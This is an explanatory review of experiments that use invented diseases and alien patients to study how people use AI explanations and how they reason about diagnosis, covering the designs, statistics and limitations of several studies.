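# Invented diseases as stand-ins for clinical decisions in studies of AI explanations

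## What an invented-disease task is and why researchers use one

An AI system that advises people on a decision can also show an explanation, which is information about why it gave a particular output, such as a rule, a highlighted region of an X-ray, or a list of influential features. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to show them to people who are making a decision. They often use an invented-disease task, in which people make a medical decision about a disease the researchers made up, often along with its symptoms or treatments. The participants are usually lay people working online.

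*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments with a typical invented-disease task. The participant plays a doctor who treats sick aliens. One alien is thirsty, vomiting and bloated, with a migraine and brain fog. The screen also shows a treatment plan of eight if-then rules that applies only to this alien. One rule is that brain fog implies low blood pressure. Another is that low blood pressure together with migraine, thirst and bloating calls for tranquilizers. A red box shows the AI's recommendation (tranquilizers) and a one-line reason (low blood pressure). The participant picks one of five medicines. Tranquilizers earn a full point because the rules leading to them use four of the five observed symptoms. Vitamins are also correct but earn half a point, because the rules leading to them use only three.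 The other medicines earn nothing.

### The parts of the task

The aliens and their illnesses are the cover story, a fictional setting that can change while the logical structure of the task stays the same. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) ran matching experiments in which the aliens wanted either medicines or meals.

A rule behind the cover story determines the right answer. Swaroop and colleagues display it as a decision set, a list of if-then rules that map observations such as symptoms to outputs such as drugs. Other researchers keep the rule off the decision screen and teach it beforehand, or let participants work it out from example cases. The task also includes the AI's advice, sometimes an explanation, and a score, which may measure correct answers, time taken, or how often the participant followed bad advice.

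Similar lists of rules, called decision sets, serve different purposes in these experiments, which makes the experiments easy to misread. In the experiments by Lage and colleagues, the decision set is the explanation. Participants read it as the reasoning of a machine learning system, although the researchers wrote it by hand, and nothing on the screen could show that the system was wrong about the alien. In the experiments by Swaroop and colleagues, the decision set is the truth about the alien and the explanation is the single line in the red box, so a careful participant can catch the AI in a mistake.

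The studies also differ in what the researchers varied. Lage and colleagues compared explanations of differing complexity. Swaroop and colleagues compared no AI help with help before the participant's first answer, help after it, and a random mix, with and without timers. The AI's recommendation always came with its explanation, so they could not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice.

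### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of explanations into three levels. In application-grounded evaluation, practitioners perform their real task or a close version of it, as when doctors diagnose patients with the system's help. In human-grounded evaluation, lay people perform a simplified task. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no participants. The researcher scores the explanation on a formal property, such as how few features it uses, and relies on earlier evidence that the property matters to human readers.

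The alien prescriptions belong to the human-grounded level. Doshi-Velez and Kim say the simple task at this level should keep the essence of the real one, but their list of open problems includes which factors matter when designing such a task. They also ask researchers to match their claims to the level of the test, so a contribution aimed at a particular application should be tested in that application or on a closely related task.

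The line between application-grounded and human-grounded evaluation is not always obvious. In *Higher Stakes, Healthier Trust?*, Johnson (2025) had lay people inspect X-rays of virtual creatures called Blockies for a made-up bone disease, Osteocuboid Degeneration. Johnson calls this approach application-grounded because it simulates a real diagnostic decision. By Doshi-Velez and Kim's definitions, however, the study is human-grounded, with an unusually elaborate cover story. Both of the application-grounded designs they describe use domain experts, even when the task is simplified, and diagnosing Blockies is not a real clinical task. Johnson's label still has some merit, because nobody knows much more about the disease than a participant who has finished the tutorial, which makes the participants its specialists in a sense. Johnson objects to many human-grounded studies for relying on proxy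 tasks, which researchers study in place of the real decision because they are easier to run or control, but diagnosing Blockies is also a proxy task.

### Why invent the disease

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, chose aliens so that participants' medical knowledge would not affect their answers. A participant who picks the right drug for an ordinary sore throat may have followed the explanation, or she may know the drug from having had a sore throat before, and researchers can't tell which from her answer. She can't rely on that experience when the patient is an alien with its own treatment plan. Narayanan and colleagues presented a different alien with every question so that each could have its own plan. Lage and colleagues did the same, and also meant it to discourage participants from applying what they had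 learned on one question to the next. In both studies the researchers made up the drugs and supplied a dictionary that assigned each one to its class (Aerove, Adenon and Athoxin were all antibiotics).

Inventing a disease does not fully exclude outside knowledge if the task uses familiar medical words. The aliens in the example above have migraines and take tranquilizers, and a participant who knows a little pharmacology might hesitate to give a tranquilizer to a patient with low blood pressure, even though the displayed rule determines the correct answer.

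Instead of inventing a disease, researchers can rename real ones or choose one that few people know. *Learning strategy impacts medical diagnostic reasoning in early learners* kept the symptoms and cases of four psychiatric diagnoses and changed only the names for one group, so that schizophrenia became "Ritners". *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* (2022), a study of symptom-checker apps, used real diseases, contrasting the little-known temporal arteritis with migraine. But online participants can look up even an obscure disease. *Does incentivising pill-taking 'crowd out' risk-information processing?* renamed the drug modafinil "Modagil" to prevent such searches, because it tested what people remembered of the drug's side-effects.

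A second reason is that the researcher sets the correct answer. With real patients, someone has to establish the right diagnosis, and experts may disagree about it or the grounds for it. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), physicians first wrote their own explanations so that the researchers could check whether the task was objective enough and whether the experts agreed. Johnson did not need this check, because a program draws each Blocky from chosen settings, and a Blocky is sick if it has at least two of four symptoms, one of which is a strongly bent spine. Researchers can also control the explanations. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) used hypothetical models and explanations created for the study, so the researchers could decide separately whether an explanation described its model truthfully and whether it fitted what the participant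 already believed.

Researchers can also set how hard the cases are and how often the AI errs. Swaroop and colleagues wrote easy and hard puzzles with similar numbers and lengths of lines, so that participants could not tell them apart at a glance. They gave the AI about a 60% chance of recommending the best medicine, 20% a suboptimal one and 20% a wrong one, for an average score of 0.70. Researchers need the AI to make some errors so they can see whether people follow bad advice. A clinical model that errs once in twenty cases would make two errors in a set of forty. Johnson selected forty X-rays, twelve of which the model had got wrong.

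Invented diseases also let researchers recruit lay people, who are easier to find in large numbers than physicians. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, of whom 367 passed the practice questions and the other checks. Swaroop and colleagues analyzed data from 159 people in one experiment and 316 in another, at a base payment of $7 for a median of just under 40 minutes. The study of argumentative explanations had eight physicians, who each spent about an hour and a half on it. Some medical samples are larger. For *Fool Me Once?* (2024), the researchers recruited 85 medical students and doctors to read chest X-rays, through mailing lists and networks mainly in Britain and Romania, and paid each a voucher worth $38 for an hour. Sample size also limits which questions researchers can study. The second experiment by Swaroop and colleagues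 had eight separate conditions, so with eight physicians there would have been only one per condition.

The last reason is ethical. An experiment on bad advice has to give participants bad advice. If the advice concerned real patients, it could harm them, and if it concerned a real disease on paper, a lay participant could leave with a false belief about that disease, whereas a false belief about an alien's need for vitamins does no harm. However, Swaroop and colleagues list the non-critical setting among the limitations of their work, since a doctor in an emergency room decides under quite different circumstances.

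### What participants answer, and what the score means

Three kinds of question recur in this literature. The example of the alien with brain fog can illustrate all three if we take the alien's treatment plan to be the system's explanation.

- In forward simulation, the participant predicts the AI system's output from the input and the explanation. Given the symptoms and the rules, which drug will the system recommend?
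- A verification question asks whether a given output is consistent with the input and the explanation. Do vitamins fit these symptoms and rules? (They do.)
- A counterfactual question asks whether the output would change if one input were changed. Would tranquilizers still be right if the alien had no brain fog? They would not, because nothing else on its list of symptoms implies low blood pressure.

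The counterfactual question here follows Lage and colleagues' version. Doshi-Velez and Kim had described a harder one, in which the participant must find the change that would produce a desired output.

Narayanan and colleagues call verification and counterfactual questions intrinsic because a person can answer them from the explanation and the case alone. Extrinsic tasks, such as noticing that a system is about to make a mistake, also require facts about the world. They write that researchers ultimately care about extrinsic tasks, but that a fair test of them requires all participants to start with similar knowledge and assumptions. One way to do this is to show every participant the same treatment plan.

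When participants make decisions with AI advice at hand, researchers usually worry about overreliance, measured as the share of cases with wrong or suboptimal AI advice in which the participant gives the AI's answer. If the AI errs on eight aliens and the participant matches it on four of them, overreliance is 50%. Johnson reports the complement, "healthy distrust". In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, overreliance means accepting a draft that contains errors. Figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare. The first measure also counts participants as overreliant when they would have made the same mistake unaided, which is more likely with two possible diagnoses than with five possible drugs.

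Clear scores don't guarantee construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture, which here is the usefulness of an explanation. If people verify a short rule list faster than a long one, the researcher has learned something about reading speed but must still argue that speed makes the explanation useful. Lage and colleagues say that future work needs to connect performance on their basic tasks to finding errors and deciding whether to trust a model. External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, tasks and settings, such as nurses on a ward rather than crowdworkers solving a puzzle.

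### What the missing knowledge was for

Removing prior knowledge gives the researcher control, but clinicians use that knowledge to judge explanations. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this problem by distinguishing the true mapping from cases to answers, *f*, from the mapping the AI model has learned, *g*. The model is wrong on a case *X* when *f*(*X*) ≠ *g*(*X*). Explanation methods compute the explanation from *g*, so it contains no information about *f* beyond what is already in *g*, and the model's recommendation is assumed to be the best answer *g* can give. Someone with no knowledge of the task can therefore learn from an explanation how the model behaves, but nothing more about whether it is right in this case.

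Their illustration also uses an alien, this time as the reader. It understands no human language and has to sort texts by topic. If the system highlights the word "basketball", the alien learns that the model associates that string with sports but cannot tell whether the association is sound. People catch such errors with task-specific intuitions. For prostate cancer, these might include where the prostate lies and that dark areas can indicate a tumor, which is enough to notice when a model has relied on the wrong part of the image. In experiments where the authors removed participants' intuitions, people agreed with the model more often. They note that this supports their theorems but does not directly substantiate them.

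Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) found similar intuitions in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, in which 26 people thought aloud while working with an AI on two non-medical tasks. Participants overrode the AI when they had a strong view of the outcome, when the explanation relied on features they thought irrelevant, or when they suspected a case was beyond the system's ability. A radiologist, who knows where to look on an X-ray, has far more of this kind of intuition about X-rays than a crowdworker does.

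Participants who treat aliens have more information than the alien reader, because the experiments by Swaroop and colleagues show *f* on the screen in full. Participants lack the time or patience to work through it, and the explanation helps by pointing to one intermediate symptom that they can check in a few seconds. A doctor has no such list, since medical knowledge is incomplete, differs from one doctor to the next and is sometimes mistaken. A doctor may also find an explanation persuasive or suspicious for reasons that aren't in any treatment plan. Swaroop and colleagues acknowledge that prior knowledge matters in many real settings, and that their explanations were easy to verify, which may have affected how people used the advice.

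Expertise could even reverse which of two models a person prefers. Doshi-Velez and Kim hypothesize that domain experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one. Lay participants know no facts about aliens, so they lack this reason to prefer the larger model.

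## Invented diseases in psychology experiments

Psychologists were using invented diseases by 1988, thirty years before Narayanan and colleagues published their experiments with alien patients. This earlier research did not involve advice from AI. Some psychologists taught people made-up diseases to study how they learn which symptoms go with which diagnosis. Others asked which diagnosis people prefer when several would explain the same symptoms. In both cases the researchers decided how common each disease was, so they could calculate how far people's judgments were from the true probabilities.

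### Learning a rare disease and a common one

Gluck and Bower (1988), in *From Conditioning to Category Learning*, asked whether people learn categories by the same rule that describes conditioning in animals. Gluck (2007), in *Behavioral and Neural Correlates of Error Correction in Classical Conditioning*, recalls that the broader goal was to integrate mathematical models of animal and human learning. In conditioning, an animal that already expects a shock when a light comes on learns almost nothing about a tone later added to the light, because the shock no longer surprises it. Engineers already used essentially the same rule to train simple neural networks, and Gluck and Bower tested one with four inputs for symptoms and one output for the diagnosis.

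In the first experiment, 19 university students pretended to be diagnosticians. Each student read 250 patient charts on a computer, chose between two diseases for each patient, and then saw the correct diagnosis. The disease names were fictitious, but the symptoms were real: bloody nose, stomach cramps, puffy eyes and discolored gums. Each chart listed between one and four of them. The computer gave each patient the rare disease with probability 0.25 and otherwise the common one, then drew symptoms at rates that depended on the disease. It drew the symptom most typical of the rare disease at a rate of 60% for that disease and 20% for the common one.

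Suppose a doctor knows only that a patient has this symptom. Bayes's theorem gives the probability of the rare disease:

P(rare | symptom) = (0.25 × 0.60) / (0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.20) = 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.50

Out of 1,000 patients, 250 have the rare disease, and 150 of them have the symptom. The other 750 have the common disease, and 150 of them have the symptom too. The symptom is three times as frequent in the rare disease, but the rare disease is only a third as frequent, so the two diseases are equally likely. (The computer discarded patients with no symptoms at all, which raised the two rates to about 69% and 23%. It discarded the same proportion from each disease, so the answer is still one half.)

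After the training, the students estimated what percentage of all patients with a given symptom had each disease. For this symptom, their average estimate for the rare disease was 67%. The table gives the results for all four symptoms, along with the answers someone would give if they ignored how common each disease was.

| Symptom | Rate in rare disease | Rate in common disease | True chance of rare disease | Chance if base rates are ignored | Students' mean estimate |
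|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 50% | 75% | 67% |
| 2 | 40% | 30% | 31% | 57% | 46% |
| 3 | 30% | 40% | 20% | 43% | 34% |
| 4 | 20% | 60% | 10% | 25% | 22% |

Every estimate was too high, but lower than it would have been if the students had ignored the base rates. Gluck and Bower concluded that the students gave the base rates too little weight. Most earlier demonstrations of this error used familiar stereotypes, such as engineers, and presented the base rates as numbers. These students had no stereotype of an invented disease, and they learned its frequency from cases.

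The learning rule accounts for the error through competition between symptoms. Each symptom has a weight *w*, positive if it points to the rare disease and negative if it points to the common one. After each chart, the weight of every symptom on that chart changes by

Δ*w* = β(*d* − Σ*w*)

where *d* is +1 for the rare disease and −1 for the common one, Σ*w* is the sum of the weights of the symptoms on the chart, and β sets the speed of learning. With enough training, symptom 1 settles at about +0.43 and symptom 4 at about −0.77. If a patient with the common disease has symptom 1 alone, the network's output is 0.43, which misses the target of −1 by 1.43, and the weight of symptom 1 falls accordingly. If the patient also has symptom 4, the output is −0.34 and the miss is only 0.66, so symptom 1 loses less than half as much. Patients with the common disease often do have symptom 4 as well. Symptom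 1 therefore keeps a positive weight, although it occurs equally often with both diseases.

If symptoms compete in this way, a better predictor of the rare disease should make symptom 1 seem less predictive. In a second experiment, with 34 new students, Gluck and Bower made symptom 2 occur in 90% of rare-disease cases and 10% of common-disease cases, and did the reverse for symptom 3. They did not change symptom 1, so its true figure was still 50%. The average estimate for it fell from 67% to 54%, as the rule predicts. The evidence for this fall is weaker than for the original error, since it is significant at the usual level only on a one-tailed test.

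The students did much better when they diagnosed whole charts. When a chart showed only symptom 1, the true probability of the rare disease was 67%, and over the last 50 charts students chose it 66% of the time. Across all fifteen possible charts, their choices differed from the true probabilities by an average of three percentage points. Taken alone, these choices suggest that the students had learned the diseases about as well as anyone could, but their estimates for single symptoms show a clear bias. Gluck and Bower leave open the possibility that the students learned the frequencies correctly but miscalculated when asked about one symptom.

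Matching the probabilities is also a poor way to decide. A student who always chose the rare disease for that chart would be right 67% of the time, while one who chose it in 66% of cases, without knowing which patients had it, would be right only about 55% of the time.

Gluck and Bower describe an experiment in which Medin and Edelson (1988) found a more extreme error. Participants saw symptoms A and B with one disease three times as often as symptoms A and C with another. When a new patient had B and C, most people diagnosed the rarer disease. The learning rule gives the same result. People come to expect the common disease from A alone, so they learn little about B and more about C, which is present when that expectation fails.

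### One disease or two

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked participants to explain the symptoms of an alien. Treda, one of 750 aliens on the planet Zorg, has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. Participants chose the most satisfying explanation from a list that included each disease and each pair of diseases. "Explanation" here means a candidate diagnosis, not information about why an AI system gave an output. Lombrozo paired a familiar symptom with a meaningless one so that participants could not easily rely on prior knowledge of which symptoms share a cause.

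When participants had no information about how common the diseases were, 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome alone. If the three diseases are equally common and fairly rare, one disease is more probable than two, and 39% of those who chose the single disease said it seemed more likely. Their choice therefore doesn't necessarily show a preference for simplicity.

Lombrozo therefore told another 144 students how many aliens had each disease. Tritchet's syndrome always affected 50 of the 750 aliens, while the numbers for the other two diseases varied across eight groups of 18 students. One group learned that 610 aliens had one of these diseases and 620 had the other. If the diseases are independent, about 504 aliens have both (610 × 620 / 750), which makes the pair about ten times as likely as Tritchet's syndrome. In another experiment, 108 students saw pictures of individual aliens testing positive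 or negative for each disease instead of the totals. The table covers the four sets of frequencies that Lombrozo used in both experiments.

| One disease : two diseases | Aliens with each of the two diseases | Chose one disease (written totals) | Chose one disease (individual aliens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:1 | 50 and 50 | 94% | 96% |
| 9:10 | 195 and 214 | 89% | 59% |
| 1:2 | 268 and 280 | 67% | 56% |
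| 1:10 | 610 and 620 | 39% | 41% |

Participants did respond to the frequencies, and most chose two diseases when two were ten times as likely as one. But they behaved as though the single disease started with an advantage. In the experiment with written totals, Lombrozo's regression estimated that advantage at a factor of about four, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 6. On this estimate, two diseases have to be about four times as likely as one for choices to split evenly. The individual percentages are rough because each group had only 18 people.

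Ignorance of the arithmetic explains little of this bias. In the experiment with written totals, 69% of participants solved a separate problem that required calculating a joint probability, and they were hardly more likely than the others to choose two diseases. Twelve percent may have misread the statement that a disease never causes purple spots as meaning that it prevents them, which would rule out having both diseases. When Lombrozo excluded these participants, the bias shrank only slightly.

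Telling people how many aliens had both diseases removed most of the preference for the single disease. In Lombrozo's last experiment, the pair was one and a half times as likely as the single disease, and participants were told that about 73 aliens had both. Only 17% chose the single disease, compared with 61% who saw the same frequencies without that sentence. When she omitted the sentence and asked for the most likely explanation instead of the most satisfying one, 46% chose the single disease. People seem to fall back on simplicity when they would otherwise have to work out the probability themselves. This may also be why Lagnado (1994), whose study Lombrozo describes, found no preference for simplicity. He gave his participants, 20 computer science graduate students, the joint probabilities and showed each of them several versions of the problem.

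The preference also affected memory. Among students who had seen the individual aliens, those who chose the single disease when it was improbable overestimated how common it was. At odds of 1:2, they estimated on average that 19% of the population had it, compared with 8% among students who had chosen two diseases. The true figure was just under 7%.

Later research limits how far this result extends. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* distinguishes counting every cause in an explanation from counting only the root causes. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, which had 544 adult participants, the preference was strongest when two independent symptoms had either one cause or two, as in Treda's case. It was modest for a second causal structure and reversed for a third, so Lombrozo might have found a much smaller effect with a slightly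 different story about the aliens.

Participants may also have applied some medical knowledge to Zorg. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) consider the possibility that people favor a single disease because they assume diseases are rare, in which case having one is usually more likely than having two. That assumption is sensible on Earth but fails on a planet where more than four in five inhabitants have the same disease. Giving a disease an invented name does not remove the assumption.

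### Clinicians and real disorders

Gluck and Bower tested students, as did Lombrozo. *Causal Theories of Mental Disorder Concepts* (Ahn and Kim, 2008) summarizes experiments with practicing clinical psychologists that Kim and Ahn published in 2002. The patients were hypothetical, but the disorders were real and came from the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. The manual mostly lists symptoms without describing how they cause one another, and with a few exceptions it gives a disorder's symptoms equal weight.

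Kim and Ahn asked clinicians to draw any relations they saw among a disorder's symptoms. The clinicians drew an average of 56.6 arrows per disorder, and 97% of the relations were causal or implied a cause. They also gave more diagnostic weight to symptoms they saw as causing many others. For anorexia nervosa, they rated a distorted body image as the most important criterion and the absence of menstrual periods as the least important, although the diagnostic manual then required both. Kim and Ahn also wrote descriptions of pairs of patients who met the same number of criteria. Clinicians thought the patient with the causally central symptoms was more likely to have the disorder. About an hour later, they remembered the central symptoms better, but they were also more likely to recall central symptoms that the patient had never had.

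Laypeople agreed with the general structure of the clinicians' theories. They too thought, for instance, that a depressed mood leads to suicidal tendencies. This is some evidence that lay and expert reasoning are alike, but it does not show that clinicians would make the errors students made with invented diseases. Kim and Ahn were testing something else, and the agreement concerns familiar disorders, about which laypeople already have ideas. Gluck and Bower gave their students little chance to use such ideas, because the computer chose a disease and then drew each symptom independently, so no symptom caused another.

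It is also harder to say whether the clinicians were wrong. Gluck and Bower chose the frequencies that determine the true figure for symptom 1, so an estimate of 67% is an error. The clinicians departed from a manual, but the manual might be mistaken about which symptoms matter, and Ahn and Kim argue that relying on causal theories may be rational. They also cite evidence that statistical methods of diagnosis are more accurate than clinical intuition.

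Ahn, Flanagan and colleagues (2006), in *Beliefs About Essences and the Reality of Mental Disorders*, found that mental health clinicians were less likely than novices to believe that a single shared cause underlies a mental disorder. Clinicians who doubt this might be less drawn to single-cause explanations than Lombrozo's students were. The finding is only suggestive, because the researchers asked about beliefs, and whether the symptoms of one disorder share a cause is a different question from whether a patient has one disorder or two.

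### From preferring a diagnosis to making a decision

An explanation of what caused a patient's symptoms can change how people judge the patient. Ahn, Novick and Kim (2003; also summarized by Ahn and Kim) described a woman whose insomnia led to memory problems and then to anxiety. Clinicians judged patients like her more normal if they also read what had caused the first symptom, which in her case was stress from her workload. Kim and LoSavio (2009), in *Causal explanations affect judgments of the need for psychological treatment*, found that similar information changed undergraduates' views of whether a client needed treatment. Such explanations don't necessarily improve people's judgments, and a persuasive explanation that gives the wrong cause could make them worse.

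The experiments with invented diseases did not measure whether explanations improve decisions either. Gluck and Bower told students the correct diagnosis after every chart without explaining it, and measured what the students had learned. Lombrozo measured which diagnosis people preferred and how common they thought the diseases were. She never specified what was wrong with the alien patient, Treda, and participants did not have to choose a treatment. She noted that simplicity might have a different effect when finding the cause is only one step toward choosing a patient's medication.

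## Alien medicines and the complexity of explanations

In their 2018 experiments, Narayanan and colleagues gave participants explanations in the form of decision sets, varied how complicated these were, and measured how long people took to use them. The same six researchers and Isaac Lage extended the design in 2019, and the published version is *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). Both studies tested which kinds of complexity make an explanation slower to use. They can't show whether explanations help, because every participant had one.

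The motive was practical. A developer can train a model to be simple as well as accurate by adding a penalty for complexity, called a regularizer, to the quantity that training minimizes:

prediction error + λ × complexity

A larger λ gives a simpler model, but too large a λ makes it less accurate. "Complexity" could mean the number of rules, the length of each rule or the overlap between rules. A developer who penalizes a kind of complexity that readers handle easily may lose accuracy without making the model easier to use.

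### Two stories with the same logic

In the medicine story, a machine learning system had studied a group of aliens and worked out which drugs treat each of them. In the recipe story, it had worked out what each alien likes to eat. The researchers wanted the stakes to feel different, since a bad meal is only unpleasant but a bad prescription could be fatal. They kept the logic identical. Each symptom in one story had a counterpart in the other, such as snow or the weekend, and each class of drugs had a matching class of food. Here is a small decision set in the style of the experiments, written out for both stories:

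| Medicine story | Recipe story |
|---|---|
| hoarse and (coughing or feverish) → antibiotics | snowing and (weekend or laughing) → grains |
| anxious and (coughing or feverish) → painkillers | raining and (weekend or laughing) → spices |
| sleepy → vitamins | calm → dairy |

The on-screen dictionary listed foods by class, as it did drugs. Bagels, rice and pasta, for instance, were grains. Each invented drug name began with the first letter of its class, which was meant to make the drugs about as easy to handle as the foods.

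Suppose an alien is hoarse and coughing. In a simulation question, the participant chooses a drug to treat the alien. The first line of the decision set applies, so any antibiotic in the dictionary is correct. In a verification question, the participant is given a drug, such as the antibiotic Adenon, and decides whether it would treat the alien, which it would. In a counterfactual question, the participant decides whether Adenon's effectiveness would change if the alien were anxious instead of hoarse. It would, because the second line would then apply, and that line calls for painkillers. The recipe version works the same way. For example, bagels satisfy the alien on a snowy weekend but not on a rainy one.

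The questions in the experiments were harder than this. Lage and colleagues gave three observations about each alien, all of which were needed to answer, and some decision sets had ten lines. They asked all three kinds of question, whereas Narayanan and colleagues asked only verification questions.

Every question came with a new alien, but Lage and colleagues used the logic of each decision set three times, once for each kind of question. They shuffled the words between uses so that participants would not recognize it.

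### What the researchers varied

The first experiment in each story varied the size of the explanation. Lage and colleagues wrote decision sets of two, five or ten lines, with either two or five terms in each line's output (the drugs or foods to the right of the arrow). They lengthened the outputs rather than the conditions because readers can quickly scan the conditions for the relevant words but have to read an output in full.

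The second experiment concerned cognitive chunks, the researchers' term for combinations of conditions that can recur in the decision set, such as "coughing or feverish" in the example above. The researchers could either leave a chunk implicit by writing it out wherever it was needed, as the example does, or make it explicit by naming it on its own line. For instance, they could write "coughing or feverish → infected" and then "hoarse and infected → antibiotics". Decision sets contained one, three or five chunks, all implicit or all explicit.

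The third experiment varied how often the alien's symptoms appeared in the decision set, from two to five times, while keeping the number of lines the same. If "hoarse" appears in five lines, a participant with a hoarse alien has five lines to consider. Machine learning researchers were already interested in this kind of complexity. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) penalized overlap between rules in their method for learning decision sets from data.

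Narayanan and colleagues had used almost the same manipulations, with two, six or ten lines, every number of chunks from one to five, and one to five repetitions. Both teams expected people to respond more slowly as complexity increased. They also expected faster responses with explicit chunks than with implicit ones, since a name can replace a long clause.

Lage and colleagues divided their 900 recruits evenly among six experiments and paid each person $3 for about 19 minutes. Participants first answered three practice questions, one of each kind, and anyone who made a mistake got a second set of three. The researchers analyzed responses only from people who answered one whole set correctly, and also excluded six who took more than five minutes on a single question.

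| Experiment | Kept, medicine story | Kept, recipe story |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation size | 69 of 150 | 59 of 150 |
| Cognitive chunks | 55 of 150 | 62 of 150 |
| Repeated terms | 52 of 150 | 70 of 150 |

The results exclude nearly three in five recruits. In their longer report, Lage and colleagues say the practice questions filtered out people who were rushing to collect their payment. In the conference paper, they say the tasks were probably hard for lay people because they had designed the tasks with expert users in mind. If the second explanation is right, the results come from lay people who were already good at this sort of logic puzzle. This kind of selection can affect any study that screens participants with practice questions.

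### How much each kind of complexity cost

The researchers estimated the effect of each change by regression. They first subtracted each participant's own average time, so that slow and fast readers could be compared, and used only the times for correct answers. For the chunk experiment in the medicine story, the equation Lage and colleagues obtained was roughly

seconds = constant + 6.0 × chunks − 13.0 × implicit + 16.3 × verification + 8.6 × counterfactual

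where "implicit" is 1 if the decision set left its chunks unnamed and 0 if it named them, and the last two terms are 1 for that kind of question and 0 otherwise. An explanation with five chunks therefore took about 24 seconds longer than an explanation with one. The table gives the corresponding estimates, in seconds, for every change to the explanation in both studies. An asterisk means that the effect was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

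| Change to the explanation | 2018, medicine | 2018, recipe | 2019, medicine | 2019, recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.3* | +3.8* | +1.2* | +1.0 |
| One more output term | +1.7 | +1.3 | +2.4* | +1.6 |
| One more chunk | +4.6* | +8.4* | +6.0* | +5.9* |
| Chunks left implicit | −11.8* | −15.3* | −13.0* | −7.9* |
| One more repetition | +2.1 | +2.4* | +1.9 | +0.9 |

Lage and colleagues conclude that developers should worry most about new concepts, then about length, and least about repetition. If they are right, penalizing overlap between rules is a poor use of a regularizer.

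I would put less weight on the order of the first two.

The evidence that new chunks slow people more than extra lines comes mostly from the second study. In the 2018 medicine story, going from two lines to ten added about 26 seconds and going from one chunk to five added about 18, so length added more time over the range tested. In the 2019 medicine story, the same changes added about 9 and 24 seconds. The time added per line fell by about two-thirds between the studies, which is too large a drop to attribute to chance. One possible reason is that Lage and colleagues held constant how often each observation appeared when they added lines, so the additional lines may have been easier to skip. Another is that they averaged over three kinds of question.

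Lines and chunks are also hard to compare. Lage and colleagues designed the chunk experiment so that participants had to work through every chunk to reach the answer, while in the size experiment they could skim past lines that didn't apply to the alien. This might partly explain why the figure was six seconds for a chunk and one second for a line.

The kind of question affected response time at least as much as the explanation did. In the size experiment, counterfactual questions took 21 seconds longer than simulation questions in the medicine story and 14 seconds longer in the recipe story, while eight more lines of explanation added less than 10 seconds in either. The extra time for counterfactual questions makes sense if participants worked out the original case before the altered one.

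### Accuracy

None of the changes to the explanation had a significant effect on accuracy in the 2019 experiments. Lage and colleagues attribute this to their instructions, which put accuracy first and speed second, so that people who found an explanation difficult slowed down instead of making mistakes. Their pilot studies fit this account. When they imposed a time limit, accuracy fell sharply, because people preferred guessing to running out of time. (Swaroop and colleagues, whose prescription task builds on this one, later made time pressure part of the experiment.)

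The screening may also have contributed, since it removed people who were prone to errors. But the remaining questions were still hard enough for people to get some wrong. In the size experiment, the odds of a correct answer were about 76% lower for counterfactual than for simulation questions in the medicine story, and about 82% lower in the recipe story.

Narayanan and colleagues found two significant effects on accuracy, both in the medicine story. More lines made people less accurate, and more chunks made them more accurate. The researchers suggest that some kinds of complexity make people think more slowly and carefully, though they could not test this. If they are right, a regularizer that minimizes reading time could remove the complexity that makes people careful.

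### A disagreement between the text and the table

In both versions of the 2019 paper, Lage and colleagues write that the number of lines and the number of output terms significantly affected response time only in the recipe story. Their tables show the opposite. The *p*-values are 0.000014 for lines and 0.00007 for output terms in the medicine story, and 0.003 and 0.04 in the recipe story. The correction for 66 tests requires a value below about 0.0008, so only the effects in the medicine story are significant.

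Three other statements conflict with the tables in the same way, and each agrees with them if "recipe" and "medicine" are swapped. Lage and colleagues write that participants found implicit chunks easier only in the recipe story, that participants answered counterfactual questions significantly more slowly everywhere except in the recipe version of the chunk experiment, and that two effects of verification questions were inconclusive in the medicine story.

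An earlier workshop paper suggests that the tables are right. In it, Lage and colleagues reported only the recipe experiments, and the estimates and group sizes exactly match the recipe column of the later tables. They also wrote that the difficulty ratings did not reproduce the advantage of implicit chunks, which fits the same column. So the length effect was most likely significant in the medicine story, and the prose has the stories reversed.

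The mistake is easy to exaggerate. Each line added 1.2 seconds in one story and 1.0 in the other, a difference well within the margin of error. Neither the text nor the table gives good reason to think that length matters in only one story. But someone who read only the text could conclude that longer explanations don't slow people down when the subject is medicine, which is the wrong lesson for anyone designing a clinical tool.

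### Why names made people slower

People were faster when chunks had no names, which surprised the researchers, who had reason to expect otherwise. The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory, but that one item can be a meaningful unit made of several parts. For example, the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA.

Part of the delay comes from the extra lines, since each named chunk needs a line for its definition. The decision sets contained three chunks on average, so naming them added three lines. At the time per line that Narayanan and colleagues measured, three lines take 10 or 11 seconds, which would account for most of the delay they found. At the shorter time per line that Lage and colleagues measured, three lines account for only a quarter to two-fifths of the delay. Lage and colleagues suggest that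 people may also prefer to find the answer in one long line instead of two short ones, or that the definitions made the decision set harder to scan.

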